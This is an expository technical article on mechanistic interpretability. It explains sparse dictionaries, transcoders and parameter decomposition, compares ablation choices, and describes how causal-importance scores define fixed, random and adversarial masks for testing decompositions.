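# Testing neural network decompositions with fixed, random and adversarial masks

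## What a decomposition is and what masking it tests

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A language model consists of millions to trillions of learned numbers, too many to follow individually, so researchers break the network into simpler parts and study those. A *decomposition* is a set of simpler components that together should reproduce what a network, or some part of it, computes. Researchers usually also claim that only a few of the components matter on any one input. They can test this claim by *masking* the components that supposedly don't matter. This means multiplying those components by numbers between 0 and 1, which switches them off wholly or partly, and checking whether the network still gives the same output.

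A network's *weights*, or parameters, are numbers stored in large matrices and fixed after training. Its *activations* are the intermediate results it computes for each input. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. Each position has a vector of activations, called the residual stream, which the model's layers add to in turn. Attention layers bring in information from other positions. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each position separately. They multiply the vector by a weight matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiply by a second matrix.

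The entries of that middle result are neurons. Many of them respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less natural parts to study than they seem. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network with more features than that must let some directions overlap. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others, but this causes little error if the features are rare. Two features can even share a single dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative. If they seldom occur together, a nonlinear readout that discards negative values recovers each almost perfectly,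 while any linear readout misses at least half of the variance.

### Decomposing activations

If features are overlapping directions, one can try to learn the directions from data. A *sparse dictionary* is a learned set of directions, few of them active at once, that reconstructs activations. Each element of the dictionary, together with its activation value, is a *latent*. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network with one hidden layer that is wider than the activation vector $x$ it receives:

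$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder (the first formula) turns $x$ into the sparse code $z$, a list of latent values. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most latents can be exactly off. The decoder then rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, one column per latent. Training minimizes

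$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term measures reconstruction error and the second adds up the latent values, which pushes most of them to zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a version of this in which the decoder matrix is the encoder matrix transposed. An automated scoring method rated their latents as easier to interpret than neurons or principal components, though the advantage shrank in later layers.

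A sparse autoencoder describes a vector of activations and leaves open how the network produced it. For MLPs, a *transcoder* goes a step further. The per-layer transcoder that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, studied has the same two formulas as the sparse autoencoder, but its target is different: from the MLP's input $x$ it must predict the MLP's output. The training loss becomes

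$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

Each transcoder latent has an encoder vector in the MLP's input space and a decoder vector in its output space, so the transcoder can replace the MLP when the model runs.

A *cross-layer transcoder* lets a latent contribute to later layers as well. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the latents at layer $\ell$ are $a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell})$, where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at that layer and JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that also zeroes small positive values. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

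$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

With per-layer transcoders, a feature that persists through ten layers may need ten latents. Here it may need only one.

Sparse dictionaries are prone to *feature splitting*, in which a decomposition given more capacity replaces one broad component with several narrower ones. Cunningham and colleagues found one latent that fires on apostrophes and whose removal mostly lowers the model's prediction of a following "s". In the same search, they found another apostrophe latent for words like "I'll" and "they'll", and a third for "don't" and "won't". The language model may handle these cases separately, but narrow latents don't prove that it does, because the training loss favours them in any case. One specialised latent can add less to the loss than two general ones. Shi and colleagues describe a constructed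 data set with just two underlying features on which a dictionary of 1,000 latents gets a better loss than the best dictionary of two.

### Decomposing weights

Both kinds of transcoder replace a piece of the network with a new piece of a different shape. *Parameter decomposition* leaves the architecture alone and splits the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix $W$ as

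$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term $U_cV_c^\top$ is a *subcomponent*, a rank-one matrix. It maps an activation vector $x$ to $U_c\,(V_c^\top x)$. The number $V_c^\top x$ measures how far $x$ points along the read direction $V_c$, and the subcomponent adds that multiple of the write direction $U_c$ to the result. The *remainder component* $\Delta$ is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Including it makes the equation exact, and training keeps it small.

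$C$ may be larger than the rank of $W$, whereas a singular value decomposition needs only as many terms as the rank. The extra subcomponents allow for superposition, in which a matrix handles more features than it has dimensions and may need a separate subcomponent for each feature. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, no matrix can have a rank above 768. The method started with 38,912 subcomponents, an average of about 1,600 per matrix, but only about 10,000 stayed in use after training, or roughly 415 per matrix.

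The approach assumes that a network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. A *mechanism* is a part of the network's computation that is used on some inputs and not on others. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account from the company where the lead developers work, gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt unrelated to France, removing that knowledge from the weights should not change what the model predicts. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that if networks were not modular in this way, nobody could decompose them into separate functional units.

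### Counting components and measuring damage

*L0*, one of three measures that recur in this literature, is the average number of components in use per input position. A latent in a sparse dictionary counts as in use when its value is above zero, and a subcomponent in a parameter decomposition when its *causal importance* is above zero. Causal importance is a score from 0 to 1 for how much a subcomponent must be kept on a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues report an L0 of 205 for their whole model. L0 values from different methods are hard to compare, because a cross-layer latent can write to many layers while a subcomponent belongs to one matrix.

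*Cross-entropy loss* measures how well a model predicts real text. It is the average of $-\ln q$ over all positions, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. The original model in the same study has a loss of 2.71, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in fifteen. To test a transcoder, Dunefsky and colleagues measure this loss on a large body of text, replace the MLP with the transcoder, measure the loss again, and report the difference.

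The *KL divergence* leaves the real text out of it and compares the masked model's predictions with the original model's. If the original gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the masked model gives it $q(t)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

which is zero only when the two sets of predictions agree completely. It can pick up changes that cross-entropy misses. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the masked model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the text continues with the first token, both models have the same cross-entropy, 0.69. The KL divergence is about 0.04, because the masked model has swapped the other two.

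### Same output, different parts

A decomposition with a low L0 and a low KL divergence uses few components and preserves the network's behaviour. Many different sets of components can achieve this, just as many different programs can sort the same list, and at most some of them correspond to what the network does. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) points out that different parameters may produce the same behaviour, so matching the behaviour does not mean that one has found the parameters responsible for it.

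The same problem arises for transcoders. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model agreed with the original's top prediction on half of their test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore freeze the attention patterns and add back the transcoder's errors, which makes the outputs match exactly. They note that even an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanisms. They compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how similarly the substitute and the original respond to perturbations. More broadly, the term means matching how the network computes its output, not just the output itself. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, likewise treat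 it as a separate claim, which neither a good reconstruction nor a useful latent can establish.

Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example of a decomposition that perfectly reconstructs the network's outputs on a set of training inputs but is only a lookup table. It has a separate low-rank component $\theta_x$ for each training input $x$, with values chosen so that the network gives exactly its original output on $x$ when only $\theta_x$ is switched on. Each $\theta_x$ is declared necessary on $x$ and unnecessary on every other input. One more component, declared unnecessary on every input, equals the original weights minus the sum of all the $\theta_x$, so the components add up to the original weights. This decomposition can be built without examining how the network computes its outputs, and it will not work on a new input.

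Masking can expose the lookup table as a false decomposition. The table passes if every supposedly unnecessary component is removed at once, because it was built only for that case. But if the other components really do nothing on $x$, leaving some of them in should also be harmless. When $\theta_x$ is switched on together with the component for some other input, there is no reason for the output to be correct.

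### Four properties of a good decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues ask for four properties in the components of a network's weights. First, the components should sum to the original weights, so that the decomposition describes this network and not another with similar behaviour. Second, as few components as possible should be necessary on any given input. Third, *every* subset of components that includes the necessary ones should be sufficient to compute the output. Fourth, each component should be simple, because otherwise treating the entire network as a single component would count as a valid decomposition.

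The lookup table has the first two properties, and its components are simple too, apart from the leftover piece. It lacks the third property, which is what masking tests. The third property also covers components that cancel out, such as when one pushes the output in some direction and another pushes it back by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so they would seem unnecessary in a test that only ever removes them together. Removing either one alone does change the output, so both count as necessary under the third property. This property also means that if one set of components accounts for the output on one input and a second set does so on another, the two sets combined should work on both inputs. This is useful in practice because explanations of single predictions can then begin to combine into an explanation of the model.

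Nobody can check every subset. The model uses about 10,000 subcomponents in total, of which 205 are necessary at a typical position, so the number of ways to keep or remove the rest has nearly 3,000 digits, even without counting partial removal. Researchers instead try a small sample: a fixed mask that removes everything unnecessary at once, masks drawn at random, or masks that an optimizer has chosen to do the most damage.

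Methods for decomposing weights have moved towards testing on harsher samples of masks. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, looked for simple components that sum to the network's weights, with only a few in use on each input. It estimated from gradients how much each component mattered, kept the top few, and trained those to reproduce the output. It worked on toy models with known mechanisms, but every component was as large as the whole network, and the results depended on guessing in advance how many components an input should need. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) switched to rank-one subcomponents and replaced the gradient estimates with a learned prediction of how far each subcomponent can be removed, trained using random masks. This worked on toy models where the earlier method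 had failed. Adversarial parameter decomposition, introduced in May 2026, adds masks optimized to do damage and a penalty on subcomponents that are necessary too often. Its developers applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is still small. Each method's developers also ran its main evaluations, and a September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues listed parameter decomposition as unaudited by third parties.

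## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

To remove, or *ablate*, part of a network's activations, researchers replace it with other values, because the later layers still need an input. The result depends on which values they use, how large a piece they replace, and at which positions in the text.

Much of the evidence about these choices comes from one task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Anna". Each attention layer has several *heads*, which move information between positions in different ways, and Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together account for most of the model's performance on the task. A set of components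 that accounts for a behaviour is called a *circuit*. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the other name, which averages 3.56 for the full model.

### The replacement value

Let $A(x)$ be a component's activation on input $x$, and let $M_A(x,a)$ be the model's output when $a$ takes the place of $A(x)$. The damage from ablation is the average KL divergence from the original output:

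$$\mathrm{damage} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\Vert\,M_A(x,a)\big)\big]$$

Four choices of $a$ are common enough to have names.

| Method | What replaces $A(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[A(x')]$, the average over a data set |
| Resample ablation | $A(x')$, where $x'$ is a random other input |
| Optimal ablation | $a^*$, the one constant that minimizes the damage |

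Zero ablation measures what happens if the component outputs nothing. But zero may be far from anything the component normally outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that later layers may also depend on the component's average output as a constant offset, so zero ablation can do damage even when the component carries no information about the input. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

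Mean ablation keeps the offset and removes only what varies across the data set, so the choice of data set matters. In the ordinary prompts one name always appears twice, and a mean over those prompts would preserve that information. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. A mean can also be a vector that the component never outputs. If a component always outputs either 1 or −1, its mean may be 0, a value the later layers never received from it in training.

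Resample ablation inserts only vectors that the component does produce. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method for testing explanations of networks, uses resampling because the claim under test is only that it doesn't matter which activation goes with which input. The behaviour may still need the activations to stay in their usual range. But resampling can insert false information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that needs one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each label a probability of one half, for a KL divergence of about 0.69. With the activation from the other input, it gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the divergence is infinite.

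Li and Janson call the loss of information *deletion* and the insertion of misleading information *spoofing*. To keep spoofing low, they propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage. They search for it by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent until the damage stops falling. In principle, the best constant can't do more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and the mean are constants themselves, and the damage from resampling is an average of the damage from different constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

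For the median attention head or MLP on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the other methods' extra damage to spoofing, because the optimal constant also carries no information about the input. As a check, they compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes activations from the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation had the highest rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, at 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling. For circuits of 1,000 connections, the lowest damage they reached was 62% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resampling.

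Optimal ablation does little damage, but it is a lenient way to test whether a component is irrelevant. It measures how well the model *could* do without the component, and Li and Janson concede that it may bring out mechanisms the model did not use for the task before. Passing this test shows that the model works with one constant in the component's place, whereas passing with resampling shows that it tolerates the component's normal range of values. Resampling is therefore closer to what Bushnaq and colleagues require of a decomposition, which is that every subset containing the necessary components should be sufficient.

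### Units, positions and partial removal

Researchers must also decide what counts as one component. It can be a neuron, a head, a whole layer, a latent in a sparse dictionary, or an *edge*, which is the connection from one component to a later one. Removing a head changes the input to every later component, whereas removing an edge changes the input to only one.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much such choices matter in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. *Faithfulness* here is the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the circuit is intact. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using mean ablation on the heads outside their circuit and treating each token position separately. Miller and colleagues repeated the test on edges, which is how the circuit was originally described, and the median score rose well above 100%. Scores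 were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and ablating at every position also lowered them. Some combinations fell below 0%, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues argue that these variants measure different things, so none of them is simply the correct one. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit in such models, but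 all three recovered it perfectly once the search and the definition of the true circuit used the same kind of ablation.

The choice of prompts also affects the scores. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on a circuit with 5% of GPT-2's edges, found using two-person prompts. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.07 on those prompts, −0.41 on prompts with filler and −0.62 on prompts with three people.

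Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position, but their prompts differ in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would be that prompt's own activation and would reveal which prompt it was, so they pool the later positions. They also leave the padding token at the start alone, because it is the same for every input and heads often attend to it when no other token stands out.

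Finally, removal can be partial. Li and Janson replace an edge's value with a mixture,

$$\alpha A(x) + (1-\alpha)\,a,$$

where $\alpha = 1$ keeps the edge and $\alpha = 0$ removes it. They use the values in between to search for circuits by gradient descent, which needs quantities that vary continuously. In parameter decomposition, partial removal is part of the test itself. A subcomponent with a causal importance of 0 should be harmless at every mask value from 0 to 1, and one with a causal importance of 0.3 at every value from 0.3 to 1. This asks for more than checking the two ends, because a nonlinear network can give the right output at both and a wrong one halfway.

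### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

A sparse dictionary never reconstructs activations perfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the value of latent $i$, $v_i$ its direction, $b$ a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ the reconstruction error. There are then two ways to remove a set $S$ of latents:

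$$\text{error kept: } x - \sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,v_i \qquad\qquad \text{error dropped: } b + \sum_{i\notin S} f_i(x)\,v_i$$

The results differ by exactly $\epsilon(x)$. Dropping the error damages the model even when $S$ is empty, so the test mixes the dictionary's faults with the mask's effects. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Marks and colleagues found that the error made up 1–15% of the variance. Dropping it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while dropping it from MLP and attention outputs did less harm. *RelP* (2025), a later study of circuit discovery, found the same pattern.

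Keeping the error avoids this damage, but the error is an unexplained vector that may carry some of the information the test was supposed to remove. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that much of the error can be predicted from the activations, so it is not just noise. However, Marks and colleagues eliminated Pythia's ability to match verbs to their subjects by ablating a few nodes of their circuits, even with every error left in, so the errors alone were not enough for that task.

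Recent studies mostly keep the dictionary's reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds it back after inserting the dictionary into the model, while *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) leaves it out of the rival method's circuits to make a comparison fair. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) subtract only the chosen latents from the residual stream, which leaves the error in place. They instructed a language model to give false answers about factual statements, then removed latents that mattered both to a truth-detecting probe and to the model's output. This flipped up to 27% of its answers, compared with 1% for random latents, and every answer was still a valid "True" or "False". However, the random sets matched the chosen ones only in number, and because most latents are inactive on any given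 input, subtracting random ones usually removes much less.

Parameter decomposition also leaves a remainder component. Bushnaq and colleagues assign it a causal importance of 0 by definition and mask it like any other unneeded component, so it cannot perform part of the computation undetected. Removing it while keeping every subcomponent whole raises the model's cross-entropy loss by only about 0.01.

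### Very large activations distort rankings

Researchers often rank latents by how much damage each does when ablated, and study the top of the list. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that in many models this ranking favors latents that depend on the random starting point of training. They trained several dictionaries on the same activations from different starting points and counted a latent as shared if another dictionary had one pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most damaging latents had no match in another run, and four other models gave similar results. Among 50 latents picked at random from these dictionaries, only 19 to 27 would have had no match.

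The cause is a handful of extremely large activations. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, 70–99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. If this direction is the first coordinate and a typical activation is (100, 0), one dictionary may build the activation from two latents that contribute (50, 8) and (50, −8), and another from a different pair whose second coordinates also cancel. Ablating one latent breaks the cancellation and leaves a stray 8 or −8 in the second coordinate, which later layers process as a different signal. Delisle and Tan confirmed this in four models by showing that removing only the part of each latent's contribution outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage.

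The same direction inflates reconstruction scores. Their dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the dictionary and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding latents aligned with that direction from the ranking also works and needs no retraining. The problem did not arise in two Gemma models, where the dominant direction holds 70–78% of the variance and around 90% of the top latents recurred. It was also absent from dictionaries trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty, because that penalty discourages building one direction from several poorly aligned latents. It affects dictionaries that limit only the number of active latents, and an ablation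 ranking from one of those is weak evidence until someone has checked it against a second training run.

### Masking weights instead of activations

Masking weights seems to avoid the question of what to put in. With a mask $m_c$ on each subcomponent and $m_\Delta$ on the remainder, a weight matrix turns its input $x$ into

$$W'x = \sum_c m_c\,U_c\,(V_c^\top x) + m_\Delta\,\Delta x.$$

The network then runs with the changed matrix and computes all later activations as usual, so nobody has to choose a mean or draw a random input.

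Setting $m_c = 0$ has the same effect as replacing $V_c^\top x$ with zero, so it is a zero ablation of that one number, and the old objection to zero ablation could apply. If $V_c^\top x$ is about 5 on every input and later layers depend on the resulting offset, masking the subcomponent also removes the offset.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe two situations in which a network does not use some of its parameters, so scaling them towards zero should not change the output. In the first, the activations are orthogonal to the parameters' input directions, so $V_c^\top x = 0$. In the second, the parameters feed a ReLU neuron that is off, and masking them has no effect unless it turns the neuron on. The language model they decomposed uses a smooth relative of ReLU that is only approximately off for negative inputs, so the second argument is less exact for that model.

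Masking a subcomponent differs from zero-ablating a head because subcomponents are trained so that masking the unneeded ones does little damage, whereas the head comes with the network. If the network needs a constant offset, some subcomponent has to supply it and should receive a high causal importance wherever the offset matters. The offset then adds to the count of necessary components instead of appearing as unexplained damage.

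Zero is not a neutral value, however. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) caution in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that setting weights to zero does not really remove a component, because it shifts later activations away from what the network normally produces. A mask may do damage because the network needed the subcomponent, or because the remaining parts work badly on the shifted activations.

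### How earlier studies tested subsets

Researchers also have to choose which components to remove together, whatever the unit and the replacement. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. A circuit can therefore match the model's performance and still leave out parts that the model would use if others were removed.

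Their *completeness* test looks for such omissions. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference with only circuit $C$ intact, and let $M$ be the full model. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$\big|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

should be small, so that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model has the same effect. With 26 heads spread over several positions there were too many subsets to check, so they sampled. Ten random subsets gave small scores, and so did removing each functional class of heads. They then built ten more subsets greedily, one node at a time, to make the score as large as possible. These reached scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

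Random sampling had thus missed failures that a simple search could find. But the greedy sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them. The search also produced similarly large scores for a deliberately crude circuit. Because both circuits failed the greedy test, it could not show which was better, whereas tests on random subsets had correctly shown that the crude circuit was worse.

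Causal scrubbing tests a full explanation, including what each part computes. Suppose the explanation is that a component only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Its activation on an input starting with 5 should then be interchangeable with its activation on an input starting with 8. The method makes all such swaps at random, working backwards from the output, and gives components that supposedly don't matter the activations from any random input. If performance drops, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, but Redwood Research acknowledge that the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis. Applied strictly, causal scrubbing treats each path through the network separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

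Shah and colleagues removed random subsets of components to estimate how much each one contributes. For an image classifier with 2,306 filters, they set the weights of a random 10% of the filters to zero, recorded the output, and repeated this 50,000 times per image. They then used linear regression to give each filter a score, so that the sum of the remaining filters' scores predicts the output for a new subset. On new subsets of the same size, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.75 with the true outputs, compared with 0.52 when the scores came from removing one filter at a time. When they removed 15% of the filters, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.38. Removing components one at a time is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of removing many together. Because the regression is fitted to typical subsets, it may not predict the effect of removing a rare, very damaging one.

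Later work has given these tests a common theory but has mostly settled for easier versions in practice. Geiger (2025) describes causal scrubbing, activation replacement, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders in one mathematical framework. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation and concedes that they are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses mean ablation and computes faithfulness as

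$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is average performance and $\emptyset$ means that every node is ablated. Its completeness test removes the whole circuit and checks that performance falls to the level of $m(\emptyset)$. This covers only one of the many subsets in Wang and colleagues' definition. Their search for the most damaging subset has a closer successor in the adversarial masks of parameter decomposition.

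## Scoring components and drawing fixed, random and adversarial masks

To mask the unneeded parts of a decomposition, researchers must first know which parts are unneeded on each input. Parameter decomposition uses a score called causal importance, which sets the lowest mask value each subcomponent may receive. The scores change from token to token, and in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, each subcomponent gets one score per token.

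### What the score means

Let $f(x;m)$ be the network's output on input $x$ when subcomponent $c$ has the mask $m_c$. If every mask is 1, including the remainder's, this is the original network. A set of scores $g_c$ is valid on $x$ if

$$f(x;m)\approx f(x;1)\quad\text{for all masks with } g_c\le m_c\le 1.$$

A subcomponent with $g_c=0$ can be removed wholly or partly, in any combination with other unneeded ones, without changing the output. A subcomponent with $g_c=1$ must stay whole. For two subcomponents, the permitted masks fill a rectangle with the original network at one corner and the pair of scores at the opposite corner. The output must stay the same for every mask in the rectangle. If every score were 1, the rectangle would shrink to a single point and the scores would pass trivially, so the useful scores are the lowest valid ones.

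Braun and colleagues had already stated this condition in terms of paths. The output must not change as one starts from the full network and turns down the unneeded components, in any order and at any speed. In their version a component was either needed or not, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* added intermediate scores.

The tolerance in $\approx$ is a matter of judgement, and a stricter one makes more subcomponents necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that their scores mostly sort subcomponents into needed and unneeded, even though the subcomponents' effects on the output vary by degree.

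### Two pairs that single removals misjudge

In the cancelling pair described earlier, subcomponent A raises a token's logit by 1 and subcomponent B lowers it by 1. With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the logit is off by $|m_A-m_B|$. Removing only one of them shifts the logit by 1, so both need a score of 1.

The answer changes if A and B are two parts of one mechanism, because a full component may consist of several subcomponents that share one mask. With a shared mask, $m_A$ always equals $m_B$, so the error is always zero and the whole component can have a score of 0. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into components only after training, so they mask A and B separately during training. They acknowledge that this is stricter than necessary and don't know whether it causes problems in practice.

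Now suppose A and B are backups for each other. Each can supply the full signal, and later layers ignore any excess, so the result is $\min(1,\,m_A+m_B)$. Either one can go, but not both. The worst permitted masks are the scores themselves, so the scores are valid only if

$$g_A+g_B\ge 1.$$

Scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all meet this condition, so the definition does not determine a unique set of scores. In practice, the training penalty on high scores influences which set results, and by the end of training it favours one score of 1 over two scores of 0.5.

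A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that a component does nothing in the original network. With scores of (1, 0), B counts as unneeded because A is enough, even though B does as much as A in the original network. Someone who removed components one at a time would make the worse mistake of concluding that neither A nor B matters. This could easily happen with the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2.

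### Responding to an input without mattering

A subcomponent can respond strongly to an input on which it is unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the response by the *subcomponent activation*,

$$a_c=\lVert U_c\rVert\,(V_c^\top x),$$

which includes the length of the write direction $U_c$ because a subcomponent can have a short read vector and a long write vector, or the reverse, and still be the same matrix.

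The clearest example is a subcomponent of a query matrix in the second attention layer. Attention compares the current token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and earlier ones, and the current token takes in the most information from the best match. This query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seems" and "remains", but its causal importance is usually high only when "it", "there" or "here" came before, so it matters in "it was announced" but typically not in "the challenge is enormous".

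This is because the query subcomponent matches two key subcomponents especially well. One responds to "it", and the other mostly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If none of these words has appeared, the query has little to match, so removing it barely changes where the model attends. The detector is also crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The query subcomponent can count as important in those cases too.

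A subcomponent with zero activation is never needed, but a large activation does not show that a subcomponent is needed, because later computations may ignore or suppress its contribution. In a network with superposition, many subcomponents will activate slightly on unrelated inputs. This is also a reason to be cautious about the usual count for sparse dictionaries, which treats every latent with a positive value as in use.

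### Estimating the scores

Measuring causal importance directly would take a separate run of the network for every combination of removals, so researchers estimate it. Braun and colleagues used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in each weight. Their score for a component $P_c$, which has an entry for every weight in the network, is

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}.$$

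Here $\theta_i$ is one weight of the network and $f_o$ is one of its $d$ outputs. The inner sum estimates how much output $o$ would change if the component were removed, assuming the output changes linearly with the weights. The outer part averages the squares of these estimates over all outputs, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

This takes one ordinary run of the network plus one backward pass per output. That is manageable for a toy model, but the language model decomposed in 2026 has an output for each of 50,277 tokens.

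The larger problem is the assumption of proportionality. Braun and colleagues themselves point to the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0, and one component supplies the entire 10. The first token gets a weight of 0.99995. The curve is almost flat there, so the drop estimated from the gradient for removing the component is only about 0.0005. Removing it would actually lower the weight to 0.5, a drop about 1,100 times as large.

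Gradients handle the cancelling pair correctly, because each member has a clear effect of its own. But they wrongly give both backups a score of 0, because with both at full strength the signal is larger than needed, and a small change to either has no effect. Gradients also don't determine how many components to keep, so the method needed that number in advance.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the gradients with small neural networks that predict $g$. A penalty pushes the predicted scores down, so the masks remove more of the components. If this changes the output, the error pushes the scores back up. Researchers don't have to decide how many components an input should need, but they still have to set the strength of the penalty.

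Each of these first scoring networks received only one number, $V_c^\top x$ for its own subcomponent at its own position, which is too little information for language. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The second "bank" probably matters more than the first for processing "manager", but if both have the same activation, a network that receives nothing else must give them the same score. Christensen and Smith therefore gave the scoring network information from other tokens. The 2026 method went further, using a single network that receives the inputs to all 24 decomposed matrices at every position.

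The scores are predictions, so a test can fail because the components are bad or because the scoring network scored good ones wrongly. The query subcomponent above, for example, is hard to score because its importance depends on which words came earlier.

### From scores to masks

Once the scores are known, a single formula produces all the permitted masks:

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1.$$

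The number $r_c$ is called a *source*. The mask is 1 regardless of the source when $g_c=1$, and equals the source when $g_c=0$. The remainder component, whose score is fixed at 0, has its own source. Scores differ between tokens, so the network in effect runs with slightly different weights at each position in the text. The masking schemes differ only in how $r$ is chosen.

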